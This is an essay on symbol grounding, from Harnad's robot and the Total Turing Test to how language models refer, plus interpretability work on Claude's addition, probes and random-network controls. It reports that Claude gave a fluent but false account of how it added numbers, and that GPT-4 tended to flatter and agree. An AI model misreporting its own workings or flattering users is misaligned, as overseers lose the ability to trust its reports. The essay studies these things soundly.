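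Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explore how a model's output could have meaning even if the model has no mind. A printing press transmits meaning that it didn't create, and they argue that even a sentence nobody has written before may inherit its meaning from the human text that a model learned from. They think a new name's reference is harder to explain this way. Suppose a gardener describes a slug she has just found and asks a model to name it. The model calls it Gerald and goes on using the name. No earlier text was about this slug, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from one. An interpretationist can say that the model intends to refer to the slug. But only the gardener has seen the slug, and the model could not have named it without her description.

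## Causal contact with the world as a way out

The gardener did not need a description of her slug, because she could see it and pick it up. Harnad thought that a machine would need the same kind of contact with things before its symbols could mean anything beyond what people read into them. He called the difficulty of giving symbols such meaning the symbol grounding problem, and in 1990 he sketched a solution. A robot would learn to recognise things through its own sensors, attach names to them, and combine those names to form new ones.

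### From horses and stripes to zebras

Harnad begins with two abilities people have when they look at horses. They can tell two horses apart, which he calls discrimination, and they can say that both are horses rather than mules, which he calls identification. These abilities are separate, since someone can tell animals apart without knowing what they are.

To discriminate between objects, the robot needs what Harnad calls iconic representations, which are internal copies that preserve the shape of the patterns objects cast on its sensors. The robot compares two horses by laying one copy over the other and registering the mismatch. It can't use these copies to identify horses, though, because a horse casts a different pattern from every angle, and some of those patterns blend into the ones cast by mules. For identification, it needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features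 that reliably separate horses from anything the robot might confuse with them.

Harnad suggested that a neural network could find those features. Such a network consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. The robot looks at an animal, the network produces a name, and someone says whether the name is right. Each correction adjusts the strengths slightly, so that the network relies more on the features that would have given the right answer. Eventually the robot calls horses "horse" and mules "mule", although nobody has written down the difference for it.

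Suppose the robot has learned "horse" and "stripes" in this way, and someone tells it that a zebra is a horse with stripes. It can now apply a word for an animal it has never seen:

| What the robot sees | Horse? | Stripes? | Zebra? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brown horse | Yes | No | No |
| A tiger | No | Yes | No |
| A deckchair | No | Yes | No |
| A zebra | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Zebra" gets its grounding from "horse" and "stripes", and can then help to define other words. Harnad thought that a robot could acquire the rest of a language by combining words like this, as long as it had learned some words directly from the things they name.

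The Chinese dictionary also defines a zebra as a striped horse. Someone who has only the dictionary learns that one unreadable character is defined by two others. The robot learns more from the same definition because it can identify horses and stripes without the dictionary.

The system can also apply a word wrongly, which could never happen with Dietrich's `x`. If it sees a horse in a striped blanket, it will say "zebra", and once corrected it will look for a more reliable feature than stripes. Harnad compares this with "gold", a word that people could have learned to apply to any shiny yellow metal until they found out about fool's gold. They would then have needed new features, but "gold" would still have been the right word for what they had been trying to pick out.

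### Tags on the enclosures

A zoo could connect a computer's symbols with zebras much more simply. The staff fix a numbered tag to each enclosure, someone types in a table that pairs tag 0417 with ZEBRA, and a scanner prints the word whenever it reads that tag. But if a keeper moves the tag to the tapirs, the scanner will print ZEBRA in front of a tapir, and nothing in the machine could reveal the mistake. The connection between the word and the animal depends on the person who put up the tags.

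Dyer had described grounding as setting up a physical correspondence between the symbols in a dictionary and things in the world. The zoo has such a correspondence, but it depends on an interpreter, and Harnad objected to Dyer's description for this reason. He required the robot itself to sort, handle, name and describe the objects, using the patterns they cast on its sensors.

Harnad's robot still needs people to tell it when "horse" is the right word, just as children learn words from other people. After training, however, it no longer needs its teachers, and what it says depends on which animal is in front of it.

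Harnad also doubted that engineers could build such a robot by attaching a camera to a computer. He thought most of the robot's internal processing would probably not be symbol manipulation, but his account of grounding doesn't depend on this. A robot that could sort real zebras would be just as well connected to zebras if nearly all its internal processing were computation.

### The Total Turing Test

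Sorting zebras is a small skill, and machines can acquire small skills in many ways. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, calls a model of one such skill a "toy". Many quite different machines can play chess, but far fewer could play chess, find a lost glove and argue about whose turn it is to cook. He therefore wanted a test that covered everything people can do. The Total Turing Test (TTT) is one of a series, in which each test includes the ones before it:

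| Test | What must be indistinguishable from a person |
|---|---|
| Turing Test (TT) | Written conversation, for a lifetime |
| Total Turing Test (TTT) | Dealings with objects and people as well |
| The next level | The internal workings of the brain as well |
| The highest level | Every physical detail |

The TT leaves out anything that isn't a symbol. Harnad points out that a correspondent might enclose a blue object with a letter and ask what the pen-pal thinks of it, and a machine that could only take in text couldn't examine the object to answer. He sees a different problem at the levels above the TTT, where nobody knows which details of the brain matter for having a mind and which don't.

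Harnad supports stopping at the TTT by asking readers to imagine that nine friends of forty years all turn out to be man-made. Three of them match us only in what they do. Another three also have synthetic internal parts that surgeons could swap with ours, and the last three are made of the same molecules as we are. Harnad says none of them could safely lose their civil rights. That seems right, but it is about how to treat a friend when we are unsure. We could agree with him without any more evidence that the first three have minds.

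### A simulated robot in a simulated room

Dyer thought that neither the robot's body nor its surroundings had to be real. In his example, a program simulates a robot looking at a chair. It calculates the patterns that the robot's eyes would receive from a real chair and sends them to the part of the program that simulates the robot's brain. When the robot moves, the program calculates its new position and the new patterns. According to Dyer, this robot is grounded in its simulated world and can take the TTT there without sensors.

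Harnad first answered that a simulated environment gives only simulated grounding, just as a simulated aeroplane gives only simulated flight. In 1993 he clarified that he objected only to a virtual robot in a virtual world. A real robot in a virtual world was as acceptable to him as a person in one, because it had real sensors that received real energy.

That position is hard to defend. Suppose a robot's camera faces a screen that shows a computer-generated zebra. By Harnad's standard, this robot can be grounded. Now suppose an engineer unplugs the camera and sends the same signals straight down the cable. The rest of the system runs as before, and it is hard to believe that its symbols had meaning only because light crossed the gap between the screen and the lens. Harnad could reply that in the right kind of robot, sensing would run through the whole system, so there would be no point at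 which to unplug the camera. But this reply relies on his guess about how such a robot would have to work.

Dyer's proposal has a different weakness. If a robot has only ever met simulated zebras, its word "zebra" is connected to data in the simulation program. The programmers know that these data stand for animals in Africa, but the robot's only connection to those animals is through the programmers. A good simulation could give us reason to expect the robot to cope well with real zebras, but it would not show that the robot's word already referred to them.

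Dyer also argued that the ordinary Turing Test already checks for grounding, if the judges ask the right questions. They might ask how an apple feels when you rub it against your cheek, or how the sound changes when you cup your hand and hit the bath water faster. They might tell the candidate to pull up its shirt, hold it with its chin, and say how much of its stomach is showing. He said a machine would have to do these things with a real body, simulate doing them, or imagine them in order to answer. He thought such questions were a better test than watching a robot move, because cats and dogs move superbly but, in his opinion, do not know that they know anything.

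The questions are well chosen, but an answer does not show where the knowledge came from. Someone who had never held an apple could have read that apples are cool and smooth.

### Whether sensors are just more computation

McDermott agreed with Harnad that grounding was important but thought Harnad's idea of computation was too narrow. Computationalists count many kinds of device as computers, including sensors and neural networks, so whatever grounds the symbols in those devices should also ground them in most other computers. McDermott imagined how a brain might measure the delay between a sound reaching one ear and reaching the other. A voltage starts to rise when the sound reaches the first ear, and the brain reads it when the sound reaches the second. This isn't obviously symbol manipulation, but a digital clock and counter could replace the voltage.

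Much of this dispute is about the word "computer". Harnad says a computer with sensors is no longer just a computer, whereas McDermott would call the whole thing a computational system. They could agree on every fact about a robot and still describe it differently. McDermott's broader definition doesn't help show that Dyer's COUNT or the gardening program understands, because neither has any sensors.

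McDermott also said that grounding symbols is easy in practice, since any sensor will do, and so will a teletype connected to somebody who can see (an example he got from Hayes). The teletype fails Harnad's standard because its connection with the world runs through the mind of the person typing.

McDermott found it hard to define "symbol" and "meaning" without mentioning an observer. For everyday purposes, a weather program refers to a storm because the meteorologists who use it find that reading convenient. He hoped that someone would find a causal link between storms and internal symbols that explained reference in both the program and the meteorologists. He argued that without such a link, nobody could coherently explain how the universe came to contain observers.

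### What a robot's behaviour is evidence of

Searle objected that the TTT only adds more behaviour to the TT. An electric engine and a petrol engine can deliver the same power without having the same internal states, and Searle saw no reason why this should not also hold for a robot and a person that behave alike. He also argued that the word "grounding" is unnecessary if it means the same as the content of a thought, and irrelevant to the study of the mind if it means something else.

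The dilemma leaves out Harnad's view that grounding is necessary for thoughts to have content but is not the same as having content. In reply to the point about engines, Harnad said that Searle faced the same problem. Searle allowed that an artificial brain might use other materials, as long as it had the relevant causal powers of a real one, but somebody would still have to find out which powers were relevant. Harnad thought the best way to find out was to build a system that could do everything a person can.

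He also argued from evolution that if mindless creatures could do everything we do, natural selection could not have favoured us over them, because it responds only to what creatures do. This makes it a little more plausible that minds and abilities go together, but it doesn't rule out a mindless robot with the same abilities. Similarly, natural selection favoured hearts that pump well, and those hearts also thump, but an engineer can build a pump that doesn't thump.

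Hauser objected that Harnad could not consistently prefer the TTT to the Turing test while holding that private experience is the only evidence of a mind. He is right if both are tests for experience, because a robot that felt nothing might pass either. But the TTT is clearly the better test for grounding, since the judges can put an object in front of the candidate and see how the candidate responds.

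Hauser also complained that the TTT sets the standard too high. People say that a dog wants to go out, although the dog can't do most of what a person can. But Harnad doesn't seem to have meant the test as a requirement for having a mind. He wrote in 2001 that he believed all animals with nervous tissue had minds.

Another of Hauser's arguments concerns Searle's periscope. Harnad had said that Searle could stand in for a robot's eyes only by looking at things, and then he would be seeing. Hauser answered with blindsight, a condition in which people respond correctly to objects they say they cannot see. Searle might process the light that way and truthfully report that he saw nothing. But his report would not show whether the robot saw anything, because the periscope works only on systems that do nothing but compute.

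Harnad claimed less for grounding than some of these objections suggest. He accepted that a grounded robot might have no mind, and told Dyer only that grounding "gets us out of the hermeneutic circle". If a robot is grounded, a critic can still say that it understands nothing, but can no longer say that its symbols are connected with things only in somebody's head.

### What the robot's word refers to

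Even so, somebody has to say what the robot's symbols are connected to. A zebra walks past, the robot says "zebra", and an observer reports that the word refers to the animal. But it might refer to the stripes, the pattern on the camera's sensor, or the front half of the zebra. All of these were present whenever the robot got the word right. The coin detector that was moved to Panama also had a good causal connection to coins, but Dennett thought nothing inside it determined which coin its state meant.

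Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise a similar difficulty for Harnad. His iconic and categorical representations are themselves only states of the robot, so connecting the word "horse" to them does not explain how they come to be about horses. Harnad agreed that an icon on its own means no more than the image in a camera, and relied on the causal chain from the horse to the icon. But one thing can cause another without being represented by it. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, yet we don't suppose that the smoke represents anything.

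Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore draw on theories that add two conditions. The system must use the information, and learning or natural selection must have given the state a function that it can perform badly. Their example is a group of cells in the primary visual cortex that respond to edges. Evolution kept the cells because they do this. If one fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents what is there.

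The robot's lessons give its word a history of this kind. Suppose its teachers corrected it whenever it said "zebra" when shown a striped blanket, or a life-size photograph that produced the same pattern on its sensor as a real zebra. The word then refers neither to stripes nor to patterns on the sensor. After the teachers have gone, an observer can test this with more blankets and photographs. If nobody ever showed the robot a carefully painted donkey, its training may not determine whether calling one a zebra would be a mistake, but people also learn words without seeing every lookalike.

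The claim "Its word refers to zebras" is therefore an interpretation, like any claim about what a symbol stands for. Unlike a fortune-teller's reading, it could turn out false, and the facts that would make it false (the animals, the sensor and the corrections) don't come from the observer. Harnad wondered whether this gave the robot's symbols a meaning of their own or only a "stronger" kind of borrowed meaning. He thought neither logic nor experiment could decide, because he reserved meaning of one's own for conscious thoughts. Someone who uses "reference" as McDermott or Coelho Mollo and Millière do can give a more definite answer.

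### Language models and second-hand contact

A language model trained only on text has had no lessons with animals. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a program to an octopus in a story that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) retells. Two people stranded on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. It has never seen a coconut, and Bender and Koller expected it to give itself away when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult.

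Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so in their version of the story the islanders may never notice the change. This undermines Dyer's use of written questions. If a program can learn from text to talk sensibly about coconuts, its remarks about apples and bath water don't show that it has ever been in contact with either, or even that it simulates such contact.

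Language models are also awkward for Harnad, who had conjectured that our ability to use language depends on our ability to perceive and handle things. Hauser saw that this conjecture would make the TTT unnecessary, because nothing could hold a lifelong conversation without those other abilities. Language models have not shown that a program can keep up a correspondence for a lifetime, but they have got much further with text alone than the conjecture would lead us to expect.

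In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) discusses this with the language model GPT-4. He is surprised by what ChatGPT can do. He maintains that it doesn't understand, but adds that we don't know how it does so well without understanding. He suggests that it may benefit from the experience of the people who wrote its training text. People who write about horses have mostly seen some, or have learned the word from people who had. Their sentences therefore preserve a great deal about what horses look like and do, and a model can use this without ever having seen a horse. Harnad calls the grounding that people get from verbal definitions "parasitic" on sensory grounding, which ChatGPT lacks. He also suspects that language itself, at this scale, has regularities that help, such as perhaps a partial resemblance between sentences and what they describe. He offers these explanations as hunches.

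*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues, adopts the word "parasitism" and argues that language models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it, because they work entirely on text that people have already grounded through their bodies, their dealings with things and their shared practices. The paper concludes that a model cannot add to this grounding and can only subtract from it, by making things up. That is fair as a claim about grounding, but a model might still add to what people know. If it inferred something new by combining two reports about horses, written by people who had never read each other's work, the conclusion could be true even though the model's only contact with horses was through the reports.

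*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes a causal chain from the world to a model's output. Things in the world shape what people do, which shapes how they talk. Their talk becomes training data, and training shapes the numbers inside the model, which determine what it produces. On this account, if a model's words refer to anything, they do so derivatively, through people's contact with the world.

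By Harnad's standard this is not grounding, since the chain passes through human minds. But the hermeneutic circle concerns the people who read the output, not those who wrote the text. The chain from horses to the model would exist even if nobody read the model's output, so an observer who takes its word "horse" to be about horses is not projecting a meaning onto it the way a fortune-teller projects a ship onto tea leaves. This doesn't show that the model understands, just as the niece's correct reading of her aunt's notebook didn't show that the notebook understood.

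### Ratings, pictures and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some language models have more than this second-hand connection. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further on human feedback. People rate its answers, and the training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. In their view, this can give the model's internal states the sort of history that reference requires, in which a state has a function and can fail to perform it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes, however, that Coelho Mollo and Millière think some models can achieve reference in limited areas without human feedback, and that they decline to say whether any model understands language.

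Whether this works depends on what the raters reward. Training will favour states that track the facts if raters check answers and mark down false ones, but states that track what people like to hear if raters prefer answers that agree with them. Before his discussion with GPT-4, Harnad had to ask it to suppress its "overtrained tendency to flatter and agree". Training that rewards agreement might give a state the function of pleasing people who talk about horses rather than that of representing horses.

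Many models now learn from pictures too. Developers commonly collect millions of captioned images and train a network to match each caption to its image. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, GPT-4 was trained on images, so the model Harnad was talking to had not learned from text alone. Such training resembles his plan for the robot in some ways. A camera records a zebra's stripes without anyone interpreting them, and the caption takes the place of the teacher who says "zebra". If a correspondent enclosed a photograph with a letter, a model trained on images and text could comment on it, though it still could not pick up the blue object.

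Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pictures and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They imagine that millions of people have a device, the "sensorigraph", that records everything they perceive and do from birth, and that a network learns from the recordings to predict what comes next. The network's words would be connected with sights, sounds and movements. They conclude that such connections alone don't amount to reference, because the network, like a language model, would learn only from records of other people's dealings with the world.

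They are right that one doesn't imply the other, but this network might well meet their own conditions for reference. If it predicts that a zebra will stop and the recording shows it trotting on, the zebra's behaviour corrects the prediction, whatever anyone thought or said about it. Corrections from captions, and even more from ratings, depend on people's judgements.

A robot could go further by acting on things and learning from the results. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Gato, a network from 2022 that learned from text, images, button presses and the forces at a robot's joints. Training on such data does not by itself show that the network's words are grounded. An experimenter could test this by adapting Harnad's zebra example. The experimenter would define an unfamiliar animal in words the robot had already learned from contact with things, then ask the robot to pick out the animal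 and describe it. Any language model the robot used would already have been trained on text about zebras, so the experimenter would have to make up an animal and build one.

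## Evidence from inside language models

An experimenter who built an animal to test a robot's vocabulary would still judge the robot by its behavior. A language model allows another kind of test, because anyone with a copy can record and change any number it computes. Models now answer mathematical questions far beyond those Dyer designed COUNT to handle, and *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes mathematical reasoning as an increasingly common benchmark for them, so people no longer dispute their performance.

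The numbers inside a language model don't come with labels. A researcher who says that one of them stands for "a number ending in 6" is interpreting a symbol, just like the observer of the gardening program. Looking inside the model may therefore leave her in the hermeneutic circle and only change which symbols she interprets.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A language model splits text into words or pieces of words and turns each piece into a long list of numbers. A series of layers alters the list one after another, and the last layer gives a score to every possible next piece of text. Researchers call the numbers produced along the way activations.

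A single activation rarely has an obvious meaning, because it may respond to many unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) addressed this by using a second network that imitates the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model their company, Anthropic, released in October 2024. The second network has 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. The researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them, then traced which features influenced which.

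When Claude added 36 and 59, they found two parallel paths. On one path, features for roughly 36 and roughly 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is what Claude answered. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) study these sums more fully in a companion paper.

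The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn at school. But the features behind its answer in this conversation were the same as before. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Claude had no insight into its own method. They suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add in a different way.

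Dyer wanted COUNT to be able to report whether it had looked up a product or worked it out. Claude produced a fluent but wrong report of this kind, so an observer can't rely on a model's reports about its own workings. Claude may still understand addition, just as a cyclist can ride even if she is mistaken about how she keeps her balance.

Lindsey and colleagues also tested their labels by changing the features. In one example, the text cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, so adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year, 1995. The feature for 6 and 9 was active here too, although the text contained no plus sign. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. The last digit changed to 8, as the labels implied, because 9 plus 9 is 18.

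This result isn't strong evidence on its own, because an 8 would have turned up about one time in ten if the replacement had merely scrambled the last digit. The evidence is stronger because the researchers fixed their labels before measuring the effects of any change. The same feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. But Lindsey and colleagues chose which cases to present, and they say that their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

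### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three downloadable language models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

They first looked at GPT-J's activations for single numbers. Part of the activity grew steadily with the number. Another part repeated itself, most clearly every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They therefore proposed that the activations for a number *a* follow a fixed formula,

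activations ≈ *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where *C* is a table of coefficients that they fitted to the data. The bracket holds nine numbers. With a single value of *T*, the formula describes a helix, like a spring, which goes round in a circle as it climbs.

Each value of *T* works like a dial with that many positions. To add 59 to 36, the model needs to turn each dial on from its position for 36 by the amount for 59:

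| Positions on the dial | 36 | 59 | After turning | Position for 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 5, which is 0 again | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 15, which is 5 again | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 95 |

The dial with 100 positions would be enough if the model could read it perfectly. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the other dials protect against errors. They found that a straight line fitted GPT-J's activations very closely, but when they used the line to do sums up to about 100, it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

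A formula that fits the activations might still describe something the model doesn't use. To test this, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum such as 36 + 59 and saved its state at the first number. Then they ran it on another sum, such as 12 + 59, replaced the state for 12 with the saved one, and measured how much the score for 95 rose. At the most effective layer, the complete saved state raised the score by 8.34 on average. A state rebuilt from the helix formula raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A general-purpose statistical summary with as many components raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. Removing only the helix from the state harmed performance about as much as removing the whole state.

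They also checked whether the formula was so flexible that it would fit anything. When they fitted it to 80% of the numbers and transplanted states rebuilt from the formula for the other 20%, it still beat the statistical summary. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the resulting helix had no effect on the model's answers.

When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was ten too low 45.7% of the time and ten too high 27.9% of the time. The low answers don't seem to come from forgetting to carry, although someone who expected the school method might see it here, because a child who forgets to carry also gets an answer ten too low. Forgetting to carry should make these errors especially common where the last digits add up to ten or more, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency of that kind. They think the errors arise in the later layers, which turn the helix into an answer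 and give some support to numbers ten away from the right one.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find out exactly how GPT-J combines the two helices into one. Their evidence is weaker for Llama, which they think probably uses a modified method. On three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the statistical summary.

Still, both studies make it unlikely that these models recall complete sums, as Dietrich's device recalled that 4 × 7 is 28. Claude does seem to recall that adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 gives a number ending in 5. It is hard to rule out the recall of complete sums from conversation alone.

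However, the helix does not determine what the model's states mean. Someone could read each state as the negative of the usual number, and the sums would still be correct, because −36 and −59 make −95. The usual reading is better only because of how people use the input and output numerals, as with the keys and display of a pocket calculator.

### What a probe can add

Both teams used interventions, meaning they changed an internal state and checked whether the output changed as their interpretation predicted. Researchers also use a simpler tool, the probe, which is a small classifier trained to read some property off a model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model distinguishes nouns from verbs. She records its activations for thousands of words, labels each as a noun or a verb, trains the probe on them, and tests it on new sentences. If the probe is right 97% of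 the time, she may conclude that the model represents parts of speech.

But the probe may have learned them in its own training. It could identify the activations that belong to the word "lettuce" and have memorised that "lettuce" is a noun. The grammar would then be in the probe, much as the program that Putnam's rock "ran" was in the observer's grouping of its states.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They gave every word one of 45 tags at random and used the same tag wherever the word occurred, so that "lettuce" might always be a 12. No language model could have learned these tags from ordinary text, so a probe that predicts them well must be good at memorising. Hewitt and Liang subtracted a probe's accuracy on the random tags from its accuracy on real parts of speech, and called the difference its selectivity.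 Here are some of their results for ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, which only takes weighted sums of the activations | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes look equally good when judged only on parts of speech. The results on random tags show that the network with 1,000 units could have learned much of the tagging itself, rather than reading it from the language model. A codebreaker has a similar problem with a long key, which can turn a ciphertext into a readable message that the sender never wrote.

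According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means that we cannot tell whether the probe relied on something irrelevant. It does not show that the model lacks the information. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which gets answers from a language model through prompts, predicted random tags correctly 74.48% of the time. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective method, although other tests had pointed the opposite way. The paper questions whether success on random tags comes only from the probe. A model's activations identify the word, which may make any tag attached to it easier to learn.

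More recent studies have adapted the control to the particular shortcut their probes might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to tell which internal states, when transplanted, led a model to the right answer. States from early in the model's written reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers still did better than their controls. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average advantage was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

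A probe that passes such a test shows that the activations contain information, but the model may not use it. A botanist can infer past rainfall from a tree's rings, though the tree does nothing with that record. Researchers have to intervene in the model to find out whether it uses the information.

Even then, they can misread the result. The probes in *Refit the Probe* (2026) passed their controls. On one task where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the probes were right at least 99.97% of the time, and probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of 50%. But *Refit the Probe* warns that removing a single direction from the activations does not test whether the model needs the information, because another copy may remain in a different direction, where a newly fitted probe could find it.

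### Matching any network to any algorithm

Researchers sometimes want to show that a network follows a whole algorithm. They propose a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, then test the map by intervention.

Take a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. A model that completes the sentence should say "Juana". One algorithm for this task records whether the giver is the person named first or second, and then outputs the other name. The test goes as follows:

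1. Run the network on this sentence, and on another in which the person named first is the giver.
2. Use the map to translate both states into the algorithm's terms.
3. Replace "second" with "first" in the state for the mango sentence.
4. Translate the altered state back into activations and let the network finish.

If the network implements the algorithm, it should now output "Kristi". If its outputs match the algorithm's predictions across many pairs of sentences, researchers take this as evidence that it implements the algorithm.

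Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. For any network and any algorithm for the task, some map will match the two, provided five assumptions hold. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Every layer must preserve all the information about the input, and for each possible output, every layer must have some state that leads to it. The algorithm's steps must fit the order of the network's layers, and the network must do the task correctly.

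This reopens the loophole Chalmers noticed for devices that record all their inputs, since a network whose layers preserve all the information about the input is such a device. A language model is a more serious candidate than a rock or a wall because researchers can train a second network to find the map.

Sutter and colleagues did so with models from the Pythia family, some of them untrained, with random weights. With a sufficiently complex map, the untrained models gave the answer the algorithm predicted 100% of the time. The map also worked on the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task. The largest model began to get the names right only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, so the map had evidently learned to do the task itself.

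A linear map, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, gave a more believable result. It followed the model's own performance more closely and reached a near-perfect match only once the model was fully trained. The complex map also failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names that had not appeared in its training.

Researchers can restrict the map and test it on new material, but they still have to justify the restriction. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot prove that linear maps are the right ones, and they found that even a linear map sometimes did better than the model. Models may also store some information in ways that a linear map misses. Kantamneni and Tegmark regard their helix as evidence against the strongest version of the claim that models store everything along straight lines.

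The theorem is less of a problem for the helix itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark used a short formula with few components, and it worked on numbers they had left out of the fitting. An unrestricted map would also have fitted shuffled numbers, but the helix did not.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Random networks are also a useful check on methods for finding features. The most common is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to Pythia models of various sizes and to versions of the same models with random weights.

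Heap and colleagues took 100 features at a time and had another language model describe each one from the texts that activated it. The same model then used the descriptions to judge where the features would be active in other texts. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The scores fell almost to the level of guessing when each word was replaced with fresh random noise, so it was possible to fail the test.

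The labels for the random networks can still be true. An untrained network turns the word "slug" into much the same pattern each time, so a feature can respond to "slug" without the network having learned anything about slugs. Heap and colleagues did find that in trained models, but not in random networks, features in later layers were less tied to particular words. They recommend that researchers routinely include random networks for comparison and measure how abstract the features are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is about comparison with random baselines.

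*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares such findings to a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted social emotions. According to the paper, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks. It recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated margin of uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. For the feature that adds 6 and 9, one alternative is that it responds to those digits whether or not the text calls for a sum.

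### Too many good explanations

More than one explanation can pass these checks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could list its possible explanations.

A network can compute this function in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is true and that the inputs are not both true. Or it could check whether only the first is true, check whether only the second is true, and accept either result. These methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ.

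Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of the network that could do the whole job alone. They found 85, which had 45,543 consistent interpretations as sets of logical steps, an average of about 536 each. They then started instead with two algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. They did not count rival interpretations that differed only in swapping 0 and 1, the kind that affects the four-bit adder.

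As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations from the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Adding units is like lengthening the key to a cipher, which allows more possible readings of a message, while adding functions is like lengthening the message, which rules some of them out.

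These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not arise in large language models, though they think someone would need to show why. Addition may already be a case where it does arise. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, in which language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb carried out by particular neurones.

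One pragmatic reply is that if an explanation lets engineers predict and control a model, they may not care whether it is the only one that does. Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject a quite different account only because it needs one more unit.

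An observer who takes the pragmatic view can still learn something about Claude. The experiment with the journal *Polymer* gives a reason to think that the feature affects the last digit, whatever best explains the rest of the calculation. But if the observer wants to say that Claude really adds by one method rather than another, rival explanations matter a great deal.

### Carrying, using and understanding

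The evidence needed depends on what the observer wants to claim about a model's internal state:

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The state carries information about the last digit | A simple probe reads the digit from new examples | The probe does just as well on random labels |
| The model uses that information | Changing the state changes the answer as predicted, through a restricted map and on new examples | The answer does not change as predicted, or the same procedure works equally well on a random network |
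| The model understands addition | This depends on what understanding is | This depends on what understanding is |

An interpretation counts as evidence only if it could have failed. The claims about carrying and using information meet this criterion. The researcher still chooses the labels, but not what the network does when she changes a state, so for these claims, looking inside the network gets the observer out of the hermeneutic circle.

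Evidence from inside a model can also help determine what a state represents. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, a state represents something only if the system uses the information in it and learning or selection gave the state its function. Interventions can test whether the system uses the information, and random networks are relevant to whether learning gave the state its function. If a feature appears just as readily in an untrained network, finding it in a trained one is no evidence that training produced it.

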